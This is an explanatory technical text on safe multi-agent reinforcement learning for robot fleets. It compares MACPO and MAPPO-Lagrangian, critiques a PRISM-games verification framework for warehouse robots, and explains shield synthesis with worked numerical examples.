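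$$J_C^i(\bar\pi) \le J_C^i(\pi) + L^i(\bar\pi^i) + \nu^i \sum_{h=1}^{n} D_{\max}(\pi^h, \bar\pi^h), \qquad \nu^i = \frac{4\gamma \max |A_C^i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $L^i$ is the average cost advantage of robot $i$'s new policy while the others keep their old ones, and $D_{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence in any state. The last term covers the harm that all the policy changes could do together. The idealised algorithm lets a robot change its policy only as far as this term still fits under every robot's limit. The return cannot fall because each robot can always keep its old policy.

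The constant $\nu^i$ makes the permitted changes tiny. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest cost advantage of 1, $\nu^i$ is 39,600. If every robot is 0.1 below its limit, their divergences can total at most 0.0000025. A robot that enters a cell 50% of the time could then raise that rate to about 50.1%.

Robots would take far too long to learn at that pace, so practical MACPO uses a fixed trust region. In the walking-robot experiments, the limit was 0.0065, about 2,600 times larger, and it applied to the average divergence over visited states rather than the largest. Practical MACPO also replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations, estimates the advantages from samples, and drops the last term of the bound from its cost check.

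Dropping that term matters when robots share a risk. Suppose each of the two robots enters the free cell with probability 0.10, so they crash with probability 0.010, and the limit is 0.015. An update within the practical trust region would raise each robot's probability of entering to 0.13. Each robot assumes the other stays at 0.10, predicts a crash probability of 0.013, and passes its check. When both update, the crash probability rises to 0.0169, which exceeds the limit.

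Garg and colleagues write in their survey that constrained MARL has safety guarantees in theory but not in practice. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) add in *SafeDiSTL* that sampling error and unfinished line searches are also reasons why real neural networks may not behave as MACPO's theorem describes.

### A price on collisions

MAPPO-Lagrangian turns the limit into a price. Each robot maximises return minus $\lambda$ times its cost, where the multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below:

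$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C^i(\pi) - d^i)\right)$$

With a cost limit of 0.1, a current cost of 0.3 and a step size $\alpha$ of 0.5, the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty per collision, rises by $0.5 \times (0.3 - 0.1) = 0.1$. If each delivery earns a reward of 1, making one extra delivery per episode with 0.4 extra collisions changes the penalized reward by $1 - 2 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ when the multiplier is 2, and by $1 - 3 \times 0.4 = -0.2$ when it is 3.

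In the pseudocode for MAPPO-Lagrangian, the multiplier resets to zero at each robot's update and then adjusts over a few gradient steps, five in the experiments. Many other Lagrangian methods keep the multiplier's value from one round to the next. MAPPO-Lagrangian also replaces the trust region with clipping, which removes the incentive to make an action more than 20% more or less likely in one update.

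MAPPO-Lagrangian is much simpler to compute than MACPO because it needs only ordinary gradients. MACPO also uses the matrix $H$, whose size grows with the square of the number of network weights, so a network with 10,000 weights has an $H$ with 100 million entries. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports shorter computing times for MAPPO-Lagrangian on most of the difficult tasks.

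Gu and colleagues found that MACPO's costs fell smoothly, while five gradient steps could be too few for MAPPO-Lagrangian to satisfy the limit early in training. Carrying the Lagrange multiplier over from one update to the next causes a different problem, because the multiplier responds to past costs. While it is too low, the robots exceed the limit, and by the time they have reduced their costs, it may be too high. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on single agents, describes how standard Lagrangian updates can overshoot and oscillate in this way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns readers not to mistake the Lagrangian method for a hard safety filter such as a shield.

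### The robot-control experiments

Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms in two physics simulators, and the 2023 version added a third with a pair of robotic hands. They divided the joints of a simulated robot among several agents, so that in one task two agents controlled four joints each of a four-legged "Ant". An agent paid a cost of 1 for each unsafe step:

| Task | Unsafe step | Limit |
|---|---|---|
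| Ant | closer than 1.8 m to a wall, or fallen over | 0.2 |
| ManyAgent Ant | the same | 1, or 10 in a corridor with bends |
| HalfCheetah | closer than 9 m to a moving bomb | 5 |
| Two arms putting a peg in a hole | peg too close to a forbidden area | 30 |

The baselines were IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO, which updates agents in sequence as MACPO does but has no cost limit. Over five training runs per task, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian started with unsafe policies, soon brought their costs close to zero and kept them there. The three baselines exceeded the limits by a wide margin. HAPPO earned the highest reward throughout, so the safe methods gave up some reward. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more than MACPO, and on the Ant tasks it also earned more than unconstrained MAPPO. The 2021 version reports these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

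These tasks are very different from warehouse work. The agents are mostly parts of one body that move together, and they never have to navigate an aisle. The group left physical robots to future work, and Gu, Huang and colleagues later studied them in *Safe Multiagent Learning With Soft Constrained Policy Optimization in Real Robot Control*. In *Emergent Incident Response for Unmanned Warehouses with Multi-agent Systems*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) state a warehouse problem with a limit on violations, but they enforce the limit by replacing unsafe actions, not through a cost-limited update.

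### A limit on the average and a rule for every run

Suppose a designer limits a fleet to 0.1 expected collisions per episode, without discounting. A fleet exactly at the limit satisfies it but will still have about 100 collisions in 1,000 episodes. With RWARE's 500-step episodes and one step per second, that is about 17 collisions per day of continuous operation.

The temporal-logic rule against collisions applies to each run separately, and a single collision breaks it. The two requirements can even rank fleets differently:

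| Collisions in 1,000 episodes | Average | Within the limit of 0.1? | Episodes that satisfy the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in each of 100 episodes | 0.10 | yes | 900 |
| 10 in each of 10 episodes | 0.10 | yes | 990 |
| 150 in one episode | 0.15 | no | 999 |

A limit on the average number of collisions per episode also limits how many episodes can contain a collision. Each episode with a collision adds at least one to the total, so if the expected number per episode is 0.1, at most 10% of episodes can contain one. In the notation of PCTL, the fleet satisfies $\mathsf{P}_{\le 0.1}[\mathsf{F}\,\text{crash}]$ over an episode. But this holds only if the true average meets the limit, and the algorithm must estimate that average from few episodes. In the walking-robot tasks, a batch had 16,000 steps, or 16 full episodes. If one episode in ten contains a collision, a batch of 16 will have no collisions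 about 19% of the time.

Setting the limit to zero would close the gap, since costs that are never negative can average zero only if practically every run is free of them, but it makes training very hard. A fleet that meets a zero limit has no slack, so the idealised MACPO would rule out any change that might ever cause a collision, and its bound would in effect freeze the policies. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) defines safety as zero violation, reports that many earlier algorithms train unstably under that definition, and reformulates the optimisation problem to avoid that instability.

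### Newer work on constrained training

Two papers from October 2026 improve on the 2023 algorithms, and both apply the cost limit to undiscounted costs. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) reduces the number of real steps that training needs. Its agents learn a simulator of their environment from experience and train mostly inside it. The simulator predicted lower costs than the real ones in 17 of 18 runs, so the method sets the weight on cost from real episodes.

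On HalfCheetah, with a speed limit in place of the bomb, their agents earned a reward of 2,527 after a million steps, compared with 791 for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 207 for MACPO. The new method's average cost was 16.6, below the limit of 25. The two older algorithms had costs near zero, but only because their robots had hardly learned to move, much like the idle MAPPO fleet in RWARE. The new method did not stay within the limit throughout training, and on one Ant task its cost reached 83 at one checkpoint, more than three times the limit.

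Shmueli and Shperberg also varied the price in a simulated battle of eight units against eight. The cost is the number of units lost, plus the survivors if the team fails to defeat the enemy, and the limit was zero:

| Price of cost | Average cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| fixed at 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| learned, 0.54 at the end | 2.05 | 95% |
| fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

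At a penalty weight of 5, the agents avoided combat altogether. A warehouse fleet that penalizes collisions too heavily could similarly learn to stay parked. None of the four settings came close to the limit of zero. The paper proves that the long-run average cost meets the limit if the penalty weight does not keep growing in proportion to training time, but this result does not bound the number of episodes with a violation.

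Zheng and colleagues address costs shared by the whole team. In their example, three warehouse robots carry one large load towards an obstacle. If the load hits it and all three receive the same penalty, their corrections can conflict and leave them deadlocked. SafeDiSTL instead calculates how strongly each robot's action influenced the violation and divides the cost in proportion. If a violation costs 0.2 and the robots' shares of the influence are 60%, 30% and 10%, their penalties are 0.36, 0.18 and 0.06, which still average 0.2.

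They tested it on a simulated version of this task, with six training runs per algorithm and 500 test episodes per run. With one obstacle in the way, the results were:

| Algorithm | No contact | Reached goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no cost limit | 10.4% | 75.7% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 9.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.4% | 33.9% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 82.0% | 42.2% | 35.6% |

These percentages count whole episodes, so they come closer than an average cost to measuring whether every run obeys the rule. MACPO, which brought costs close to zero in its own paper, failed here on both measures. Researchers with a competing method ran this comparison on a task that suits their method, but it suggests that the 2021 results depended on costs that each agent could largely control by itself. SafeDiSTL also struggled with three obstacles. It avoided contact in 17.4% of episodes, compared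 with 21.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian, and reached the goal without contact in only 3.5%.

SafeDiSTL needs a simulator through which it can trace the effect of each action mathematically, which is difficult to build when robots push against things. Its cost also depends only on the worst violation so far in an episode. If the load scrapes an obstacle at a depth of 10 cm and later hits another at the same depth, the second contact adds nothing to the cost, so a warehouse operator who wants to count collisions would need a different cost function.

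## The 2024 warehouse framework of Liu and Li

Liu and Li designed their framework for warehouses where robots learn to coordinate, and they name collisions, conflicts and congestion as the main dangers. The framework combines model checking before training, as in the work at York and Imperial College, with training under a cost limit, as in MACPO. *Runtime Verification-Based Safe MARL for Optimized Safety Policy Generation for Multi-Robot Systems* divides the work into three stages.

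The first stage produces the runtime model, which Liu and Li call a safety-constrained Markov game (SCMG). In the second stage, the model checker PRISM-games tests the SCMG against formulas in the logic rPATL, and Liu and Li revise the model until it passes. In the third stage, they use the verified model to guide a training algorithm called safety-constrained policy optimization (SCPO).

Liu and Li claim that the second stage guarantees safe behaviour before training begins. Whether this claim is true depends on what the formulas mean and what happens to the model when one fails.

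### rPATL and its coalition operator

The name rPATL stands for probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards. Chen, Forejt and colleagues, in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, built it from PCTL's bounds on probabilities and an older operator for groups of players. A typical formula is

$$\langle\langle C \rangle\rangle\, \mathsf{P}_{\ge q}[\varphi]$$

Here $C$ is a group of players, called a coalition. The formula is true in a state if the coalition has a strategy that makes the behaviour $\varphi$ occur with probability at least $q$, whatever the remaining players do. A strategy is like a policy, except that it may depend on everything that has happened so far.

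To decide such a formula, the model checker treats the game as a contest between two players. One chooses for everybody in the coalition and the other for everybody else. The formula holds if

$$\exists \sigma_1\ \forall \sigma_2:\ \Pr\nolimits^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}(\varphi) \ge q$$

The formula means that the coalition has a strategy $\sigma_1$ that succeeds against every strategy $\sigma_2$ of the others. This worst-case requirement suits a robot that shares an aisle with a faulty machine or an unpredictable person, even though neither is necessarily hostile.

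A model checker can also return a number. $\mathsf{P}_{\max=?}$ gives the highest probability that the coalition can guarantee, and $\mathsf{P}_{\min=?}$ gives the lowest level at which the coalition can hold the probability. For example, suppose the two robots on either side of one free cell each choose once, at the same moment, whether to wait or enter. The outcome is *through* if exactly one enters, *stuck* if both wait, and *crash* if both enter.

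| Query | Value | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| $\langle\langle 1,2 \rangle\rangle\, \mathsf{P}_{\max=?}[\mathsf{F}\,\text{through}]$ | 1.0 | one enters, the other waits |
| $\langle\langle 1 \rangle\rangle\, \mathsf{P}_{\max=?}[\mathsf{F}\,\text{through}]$ | 0.5 | robot 1 enters with probability 0.5 |
| $\langle\langle 1 \rangle\rangle\, \mathsf{P}_{\min=?}[\mathsf{F}\,\text{crash}]$ | 0.0 | robot 1 waits |

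In the second row, robot 1 acts alone. If it enters with probability $p$, robot 2 can limit the chance of success to $1-p$ by entering or to $p$ by waiting, so robot 1 cannot guarantee more than 0.5. In the third row, robot 1 can prevent a crash on its own, but only by staying out of the cell.

Chen and colleagues defined the logic for turn-based games, in which one player chooses at a time. PRISM-games, the extension of PRISM that handles games, now also accepts concurrent games, in which players choose simultaneously. The order of choices affects what a single robot can guarantee. If robot 2 had to choose first, robot 1 could always do the opposite, and the 0.5 in the table would become 1.0. Robots in RWARE move simultaneously, so a turn-based model would overstate what each robot can guarantee on its own.

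Chen and colleagues also provide three versions of the reward operator $\mathsf{R}$, which differ in the total they assign when the players never reach their target. The first assigns an infinite total, which suits delivery time, because a shelf that never arrives should not count as a quick delivery. The second keeps the total accumulated, which makes more sense for battery use. The third assigns zero, which suits a bonus that robots earn only by finishing.

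A game model is most useful when the players have different goals. Chen and colleagues used one to find that users of a shared energy system could have a strong incentive to break its rules. Warehouse robots with one owner have no such conflict, so the coalition operator is useful there mainly for checking what some robots can guarantee when others fail.

### Refining the model with counterexamples

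When the SCMG fails a formula, Liu and Li look for a counterexample, which they define as a sequence of states and actions that violates the requirement. They then either split a state or action into more precise ones, or remove unsafe or unexpected states and actions. After each change, PRISM-games checks the model again. The loop ends when all formulas hold or no further refinement is possible.

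Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement usually refines a model by splitting merged states. It starts with a small model that allows everything the detailed system can do, and perhaps more. Suppose the small model merges wet and dry aisle cells and lets a robot skid in any of them. The model checker may then report a crash caused by a skid in a dry cell. The detailed system cannot produce that crash, so the counterexample is spurious, and separating the wet cells from the dry ones removes it. If the detailed system can produce a reported crash, the method has found a real fault.

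In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann apply this kind of refinement to a trained neural network, so the model covers the actions the network would choose. Liu and Li's second stage cannot do this because it ends before the robots have learned a policy.

Unlike splitting, removing an action changes the system under test. At the free cell, the model checker would report that both robots can enter and crash. This counterexample is real, and splitting cannot remove it. Deleting the joint action (enter, enter) makes "the robots never crash" true in the model, but on the warehouse floor both robots can still enter unless something stops them. Neither robot can obey the ban alone, because each may still enter as long as the other waits.

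Removing a state is harder still when outcomes are random. In the junction example from the York discussion, two robots in the state *close* have only one choice, and it leads to a crash with probability 0.08. To exclude every crash, an engineer has to remove *close* as well. But both the slow and the fast approach can lead to *close*, so both must also be removed, which leaves the robots no permitted move at the start. Refinement should then fail, which is useful because it shows that no policy on this floor is free of risk. If the engineer instead deleted *crash* and added its 0.08 to the probability of *passed*, the formula would hold in the model, but the model would no longer match the real junction.

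A single sequence is also not a sufficient counterexample for some formulas. One crashing sequence refutes "no run ever crashes", but refuting a bound on probability may take several. With the fast approach at the junction, the most likely sequence leading to a crash has probability 0.016 and the next most likely 0.0016. Neither exceeds a limit of 0.017 alone, but their sum does. No single sequence can refute "the robots have a good joint strategy", because a refutation has to show that every strategy fails. Two of the three formulas that Liu and Li report are of this last kind.

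### The three verification results

PRISM-games returned these values:

| Property | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\langle\langle \text{player1}, \text{player2} \rangle\rangle\, \mathsf{P}_{\max=?}[\mathsf{F}\,\text{reach\_target}]$ | 1.0 |
| 2 | $\langle\langle \text{player1}, \text{player2} \rangle\rangle\, \mathsf{R}_{\min=?}[\mathsf{C}]$ | 0.0 |
| 3 | $\langle\langle \text{player1}, \text{player2} \rangle\rangle\, \mathsf{P}_{\min=?}[\mathsf{F}\,\text{safe}]$ | 1.0 |

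All three queries put both players in the coalition. If the model has no third player, the coalition has no opponent, and the game reduces to a Markov decision process like York's. The queries would then not use anything that rPATL adds to PCTL.

These queries end in "=?", so they return a number instead of true or false, as PRISM's *The P operator* explains. To use them as requirements, somebody also has to decide which numbers count as a pass.

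Property 1 means that the best joint strategy reaches the target with certainty. It does not cover other strategies or crashes on the way.

Property 2 is about the total cost over a whole run, written $\mathsf{C}$. PRISM requires costs to be non-negative (*Reward-based properties*), so an expected total of zero means that the best strategy incurs a cost with probability zero. If the model assigns a cost to every collision, this is the most informative of the three results, because it shows that a collision-free joint strategy exists. But parked robots also have zero cost, and different strategies can produce the results for properties 1 and 2. If every route to the target involved a collision, one strategy could reach the target while another achieved zero cost by keeping the robots parked, and both results would match those reported.

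For totals of this kind, PRISM also requires a stopping game, which is a game that ends in cost-free states with probability 1 whatever the players do. The model must therefore describe a job that ends, such as one delivery or a fixed number of steps, rather than an endless shift.

Property 3 establishes only that the robots are in a "safe" state at some point, because $\mathsf{F}$ means "eventually". They could crash before or after it. The property looks like the strongest result because the whole team is in the coalition, so a minimum of 1.0 covers every joint strategy, including the worst. However, $\mathsf{F}$ also counts the starting state, so if the robots start in a "safe" state, the result is 1.0 for any model.

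The free-cell model shows how little the three results exclude. Label the starting state "safe", take *through* as the target and charge a cost of 1 for a crash:

| Query for robots 1 and 2 together | Value |
|---|---|
| Highest probability of reaching the target | 1.0 |
| Lowest expected total cost | 0.0 |
| Lowest probability of eventually being "safe" | 1.0 |
| Highest probability of a crash | 1.0 |

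The first three values match Liu and Li's exactly, and yet the robots can crash with certainty on their first move.

Property 3 can be read more generously. If "safe" holds only when a job has ended without any collision, the result means that no joint strategy in the final model can cause a collision. This can be true of a model that started with dangerous actions only if the refinement removed them. The result would then apply to trained robots only if they also could not take those actions.

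Two other formulas would express collision avoidance directly:

$$\langle\langle 1,2 \rangle\rangle\, \mathsf{P}_{\max=?}[\neg\text{crash}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{target}] \qquad \langle\langle 1,2 \rangle\rangle\, \mathsf{P}_{\min=?}[\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{crash}]$$

The first formula uses $\mathsf{U}$, "until", and gives the probability that the robots reach the target without a crash on the way under the best joint strategy. A value of 1.0 would mean that a single strategy satisfies both properties 1 and 2, but the guarantee would cover only robots that follow that strategy. The second formula gives the probability that the robots never crash under the worst joint strategy. A value of 1.0 would cover any policy the robots might later learn, provided they never leave the model. In the free-cell model, the first formula has the value 1.0 and the second 0.0.

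PRISM's *Robot Coordination*, an example model for PRISM-games, contains a query of the first type. Two robots start in opposite corners of a square grid, each heading for the other's corner, and a move can go astray with a probability the user sets. The model labels a state "crash" when both robots are in the same cell. One query computes the probability that robot 1 reaches its goal without a crash if robot 2 does everything it can to prevent this. Another adds a deadline. A third kind gives each robot its own goal and is used to find an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither robot gains by changing its strategy alone.

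Even this better formula misses robots swapping places, as the two-state monitor does, because its "crash" label covers only shared cells. On a 3 by 3 grid, two robots driving towards each other along the diagonal meet in the middle cell and crash, but on a 4 by 4 grid they swap places and the model counts them as safe. In PRISM's own results, cooperating robots do better on grids of even size, where they are more likely to "jump over each other".

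### Constrained training with SCPO

SCPO updates the robots' policies one after another in each round. Each robot collects experience, shares its observations with the others and stores the experience in a replay buffer. It then draws a batch from the buffer and estimates the advantage of each action in the batch with generalized advantage estimation, which blends short-range and long-range estimates. Next it updates its policy with a trust region, a line search and a recovery step like MACPO's, to increase its return while keeping expected cost below the limit.

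The replay buffer is a risky departure from MACPO, which estimates costs from episodes that the robots have just run with their current policies. A buffer can mix in steps from older policies. Suppose half of a batch comes from a robot's older policy, with an expected cost of 0.02, and half from its current policy, with an expected cost of 0.10. Without a correction for the age of the data, the estimate is 0.06, so the current policy appears to meet a limit of 0.08 that it actually exceeds.

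SCPO also adds intrinsic rewards, which a learner generates for itself. Such rewards often encourage robots to try unfamiliar actions, and they could help in RWARE, where deliveries are rare at first. The last line of each round requires cumulative risk and the probability of risky events to stay within bounds, but it includes no procedure for achieving this. rPATL could express the first bound with $\mathsf{R}$ and the second with $\mathsf{P}$, so checking the current policies at this point would connect the training to the verified model.

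No step in the pseudocode blocks an action before a robot takes it. In the York and Imperial College work, by contrast, the verified plan restricted what the robots could do during training. SCPO limits only the expected cost, so a policy can satisfy the limit and still crash in some runs. Even a strong result from the second stage is therefore not guaranteed to hold for the robots produced by the third.

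### The comparison in RWARE

Liu and Li compared SCPO with three algorithms from *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. All three are actor-critic methods, in which one part of the learner chooses actions and another estimates how good the situation is. In IAC, each robot learns separately from its own experience. In SNAC, all robots learn one shared policy. In SEAC, each robot has its own policy but also learns from the other robots' experience, correcting for the differences between their policies.

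| Training steps | SCPO | SEAC | SNAC | IAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3 | 15 | 18 | 23 |
| 20 million | 2 | 13 | 17 | 21 |
| 30 million | 1 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 40 million | 1 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| 50 million | 0 | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| 80 million | 0 | 7 | 12 | 15 |

Lower numbers are evidently better, and they most likely count collisions. RWARE cancels conflicting moves, so these would have to be attempted collisions or some other event that Liu and Li chose to count. If the numbers do count collisions, the SCPO fleet had far fewer from the start and none from 50 million steps on, while the other fleets were still having them at 80 million.

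A zero is hard to interpret without the number of test episodes behind it. If the robots had no collisions in 100 episodes, the true rate could still be as high as 3% of episodes, since a fleet with that rate would get through 100 episodes without a collision about 5% of the time. The table also gives single whole numbers without any measure of spread between training runs. From 20 million steps on, each baseline's count falls by exactly one every 10 million steps, except that SNAC's once stays at 15. Raw counts with an average of 15 would typically vary by about 4 from one test to the next, so these figures are probably averages or smoothed values, rounded to whole numbers. In that case, a 0 could stand for anything below 0.5.

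The collision counts should also be reported with deliveries, because a parked fleet would have no collisions. In their abstract, Liu and Li say only that the learned policy includes "a certain degree of optimization". Measuring collisions per delivery could also change the size of the differences between methods. In the hardest RWARE task in the SEAC paper, SEAC made about 70% more deliveries than IAC and 160% more than SNAC, averaged over five training runs. If IAC trailed SEAC by the same margin in Liu and Li's test, it would have had about 3.6 times as many collisions per delivery as SEAC at 80 million steps, although its raw count was only about twice as high.

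None of the three baselines is a safe method. They learn only from deliveries, with no penalty for collisions. Their collision counts probably fell because a cancelled move wastes a step and delays deliveries, which gives the fleet a slight incentive to avoid conflicts. SCPO trains with a limit on collisions, so its better result on that measure is unsurprising. Gu and colleagues had already published two safe methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, and Liu and Li cite their work. MACPO would have been the most informative baseline, because SCPO resembles it so closely that any advantage would have to come from something Liu and Li added.

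The comparison also cannot show what the verification contributed. To find out, an experimenter would need four kinds of fleet:

| | Ordinary training | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|
| No verified model | SEAC, SNAC, IAC | not in the table |
| Verified model | not in the table | SCPO |

Testing the two missing combinations would separate the effects. If SCPO did just as well with an unverified model, the improvement would be due to the cost limit. If an ordinary learner also improved with the verified model, some of the improvement would be due to the second stage.

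SCPO's shared observations are another possible explanation. SEAC's robots share experience during training, but each acts only on its own observations. If SCPO's robots also share observations while driving, they can detect each other from more than one cell away, which alone could prevent many conflicts in the aisles. A fair test would give the baselines the same information.

### A model running beside a welding cell

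Wete, Greenyer and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Robot Motion and Task Planning in Automotive Production*, also combined a PRISM model with learning, but they kept using the model after the checking was done. In their case, four robots in a car factory cell make twelve spot welds on the underside of a car body. Several robots can reach most of the welds, and some welds can only be made after others. A robot may break down at any time. It then returns to its home position for repair, and another robot can take over its task.

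The group adds collision rules to the PRISM model before any learning. A planning program computes a path for every task a robot can perform, and the group then simulates every pair of paths from two different robots. The rules forbid any pair that could bring the arms into contact. For example, one robot must not work on weld 11 while another works on weld 0. The model also contains the order of the tasks, the robots' travel times and the probability of a breakdown.

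The group's formulas have the form that Liu and Li's third property lacks. One of them is

$$\mathsf{P}_{\ge 1}[\neg\mathsf{F}(\text{position}_0 = \text{position}_1)]$$

One formula requires that, with probability 1, robots 0 and 1 are never at the same position. Other formulas require that two robots never receive the same task, that the cell repeatedly completes its cycle, and that no robot stays broken forever. If the model does not satisfy a formula, the engineers revise the model, sometimes using a counterexample from PRISM.

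During operation, a program runs the PRISM model in step with the cell. It uses signals from the robots and sensors to track where each robot is, which tasks are complete and which robots are out of order. It then works out which task assignments comply with the rules and estimates how long the cycle would take after each one. A Q-learning program chooses among the permitted assignments, starting from the model's time estimates and losing reward for every moment before the cycle ends. This arrangement is a pre-shield because the learner receives only permitted actions.

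Exhaustive model checking becomes too slow as the cell grows, so the group also used statistical model checking, which runs random simulations and tests whether a property holds often enough. They report testing one property this way, that the cell completes its cycle with probability at least 0.98. The cell passed after 113 simulated runs, which took about four seconds, and larger cells with up to ten robots also passed. Sampling gives much weaker evidence against rare events. An accident that happened once in 1,000 cycles would be absent from 113 runs about 89% of the time.

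Wete and colleagues then simulated 2,000 cycles for each of three ways to choose among the permitted actions. One chose at random. Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method, looked ahead by simulating possible continuations. The third was the Q-learner:

| Method | Average cycle, no breakdowns | Average cycle, with breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.04 s | 29.29 s |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 18.87 s | 28.58 s |
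| Q-learning | 18.80 s | 28.26 s |

Learning shortened the average cycle by 1.3% without breakdowns and by 3.5% with them. Without breakdowns, 2,000 cycles take more than ten hours, and learning saves about eight minutes of that time. The group found no violations of the safety requirements under any of the three methods.

All three methods in this experiment choose from the same permitted actions, so the difference in cycle time comes from the method of choosing, an effect that the warehouse comparison does not isolate. The random chooser was as safe as the learner, which is good evidence that safety in the simulation came from the controller rather than from what the robots had learned. The experiment does not show how many collisions the controller prevented, because no group of robots worked without it.

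The group did not test a physical cell, although the program can connect to one, and they warn that the model can become obsolete when requirements change. The method is also easier to apply in a welding cell than in a warehouse, because the robots stay in one place and follow known paths, so engineers can list the dangerous combinations in advance. A single controller assigns the tasks of all four robots together, so it can forbid a pair of tasks without either robot having to predict what the other will do.

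## Shields that correct robots' actions during learning

In the welding cell, engineers could list the dangerous combinations of actions in advance. But warehouse robots can meet almost anywhere on the floor, so a program has to work out the permitted actions from a model. This is called shield synthesis, and the usual method treats it as a game between the robots and their environment.

### Solving a safety game

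Shield synthesis needs two automata. A model of the environment describes where each joint action can lead, and a monitor, like the two-state one with *ok* and *bad*, tracks the safety rule. A program combines them into a game whose states pair a model state with a monitor state. The monitor adds little for a plain collision rule, because the robots' positions already show a crash, but it matters when the rule depends on the past. For example, if no robot may enter a charging station in the step after another has left it, the monitor must record that a robot has just left.

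In each round the robots choose a joint action $a$ and the environment chooses a response $e$, such as a skid. The robots win if the monitor never reaches *bad*. Könighofer and colleagues call a state dangerous if the environment can force a violation from it whatever the robots do. A program finds these states by working backwards from the violations:

$$D_0 = \text{Bad}, \qquad D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\, g : \text{for every } a \text{ there is an } e \text{ with } \delta(g,a,e) \in D_k \,\}$$

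Here $\delta(g,a,e)$ is the state that follows $g$ after action $a$ and response $e$. The program stops when a pass adds no new state, and the remaining states form the winning region $W$. In state $g$, the shield allows an action if every response to it leads to a state in $W$.

Suppose two aisles cross at one cell, with robot A driving east and robot B driving north. In the model, each robot is 2 cells before the crossing, 1 cell before it, in it (0) or past it, which gives 16 pairs of positions. A robot can move forward one cell or wait. The floor next to the crossing is wet, so a robot that waits at distance 1 may slide into the crossing.

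The search starts from the crash, (0,0). From (1,1), every joint action can lead there, because a robot that goes enters the crossing and a robot that waits may slide into it. So (1,1) is dangerous even though the robots have not touched. The next pass adds nothing. From (2,2) both robots can wait, for example, and from (0,1) robot A can drive on. The other 14 pairs form the winning region, and in five of them the shield has something to block:

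| Distances (A, B) | What the shield blocks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | both go | leads to (1,1) |
| (2,1) | A goes while B waits | can lead to (1,1) |
| (1,2) | B goes while A waits | can lead to (1,1) |
| (0,1) | A waits | B may enter or slide in |
| (1,0) | B waits | A may enter or slide in |

A filter that looked only one step ahead would let both robots go at (2,2), since nothing crashes in that step, but would then have no safe action left at (1,1). The shield can still let both robots wait at (2,2) forever, because waiting breaks no safety rule. Shields for liveness need further assumptions.

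If a waiting robot could also slide at distance 2, then (2,2) would be dangerous too, and no shield could protect robots that start there. Könighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the requirement in such cases. Their probabilistic shield allows an action if, after taking it, the robot could still keep the risk of a violation within the next $h$ steps at or below a limit $\varepsilon$.

With this kind of shield, the total probability of failure can still exceed the limit. In one of their examples, an agent chooses four times between a safe action and one that fails with probability 0.1, and the limit on the probability of failure over all four steps is also 0.1. The shield allows the risky action every time because the agent could choose the safe action at every later step, which would keep the risk from that point on at 0.1. An agent that takes the risky action every time fails with probability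 $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$. Shields that also count the risks already taken avoid this, but they are harder to compute and tend to be more restrictive.

Allowing some risk can still help learning. The group trained one simulated drone to deliver packages between buildings, in wind that had a 5% chance of pushing it off course at each step. When the shield limited risk to 3% or 5% over 20 steps, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than it did with no shield. With a limit of zero, it had to fly all the way round a building and earned less reward.

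### Minimum-cost shields for warehouse drones

In the main example in *Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems* (Bharadwaj, Bloem and colleagues, 2019), warehouse drones carry packages from shelves to a loading area and fly back to charge. A human operator or a planning program assigns the tasks, and the shield overwrites any assignment that would break a rule. Only one drone at a time may be in a row of shelves, at the charger or at the drop-off point. Drones must also keep a minimum distance from each other and must not run out of power away from the charger. The drones do not learn, so the example does not involve reinforcement learning.

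With several robots, a shield often has a choice of corrections. When both robots at the crossing want to go from (2,2), it can stop A, stop B or stop both. Bharadwaj and colleagues choose by cost. If $o$ is the joint action that the robots chose and $o'$ is the shield's output, their two main cost functions are

$$c_B(o,o') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } o = o' \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad c_\#(o,o') = |\{\, i : o_i \ne o'_i \,\}|$$

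The boolean cost $c_B$ is 1 for any correction. The counting cost $c_\#$ is the number of robots whose action changes, so it is 2 when the shield stops both robots and 1 when it stops one. A designer can also assign a higher cost to correcting a particular robot, perhaps because it carries an urgent order.

A correction can last several steps, until the shield's output matches the robots' choices again. An optimal shield minimizes the worst-case total penalty for interfering during that period. In one published run on a small grid, two robots compete for the charging station. The shield first keeps robot 2 out. It then sends robot 1 away from the station, although interfering with robot 1 carries a higher penalty, and holds robot 2 back for one more step because the rules don't allow it to enter immediately after robot 1 leaves.

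The worst case would have no upper limit if robots could choose wrong actions forever, so the method assumes that at most $b$ wrong outputs occur in a row.

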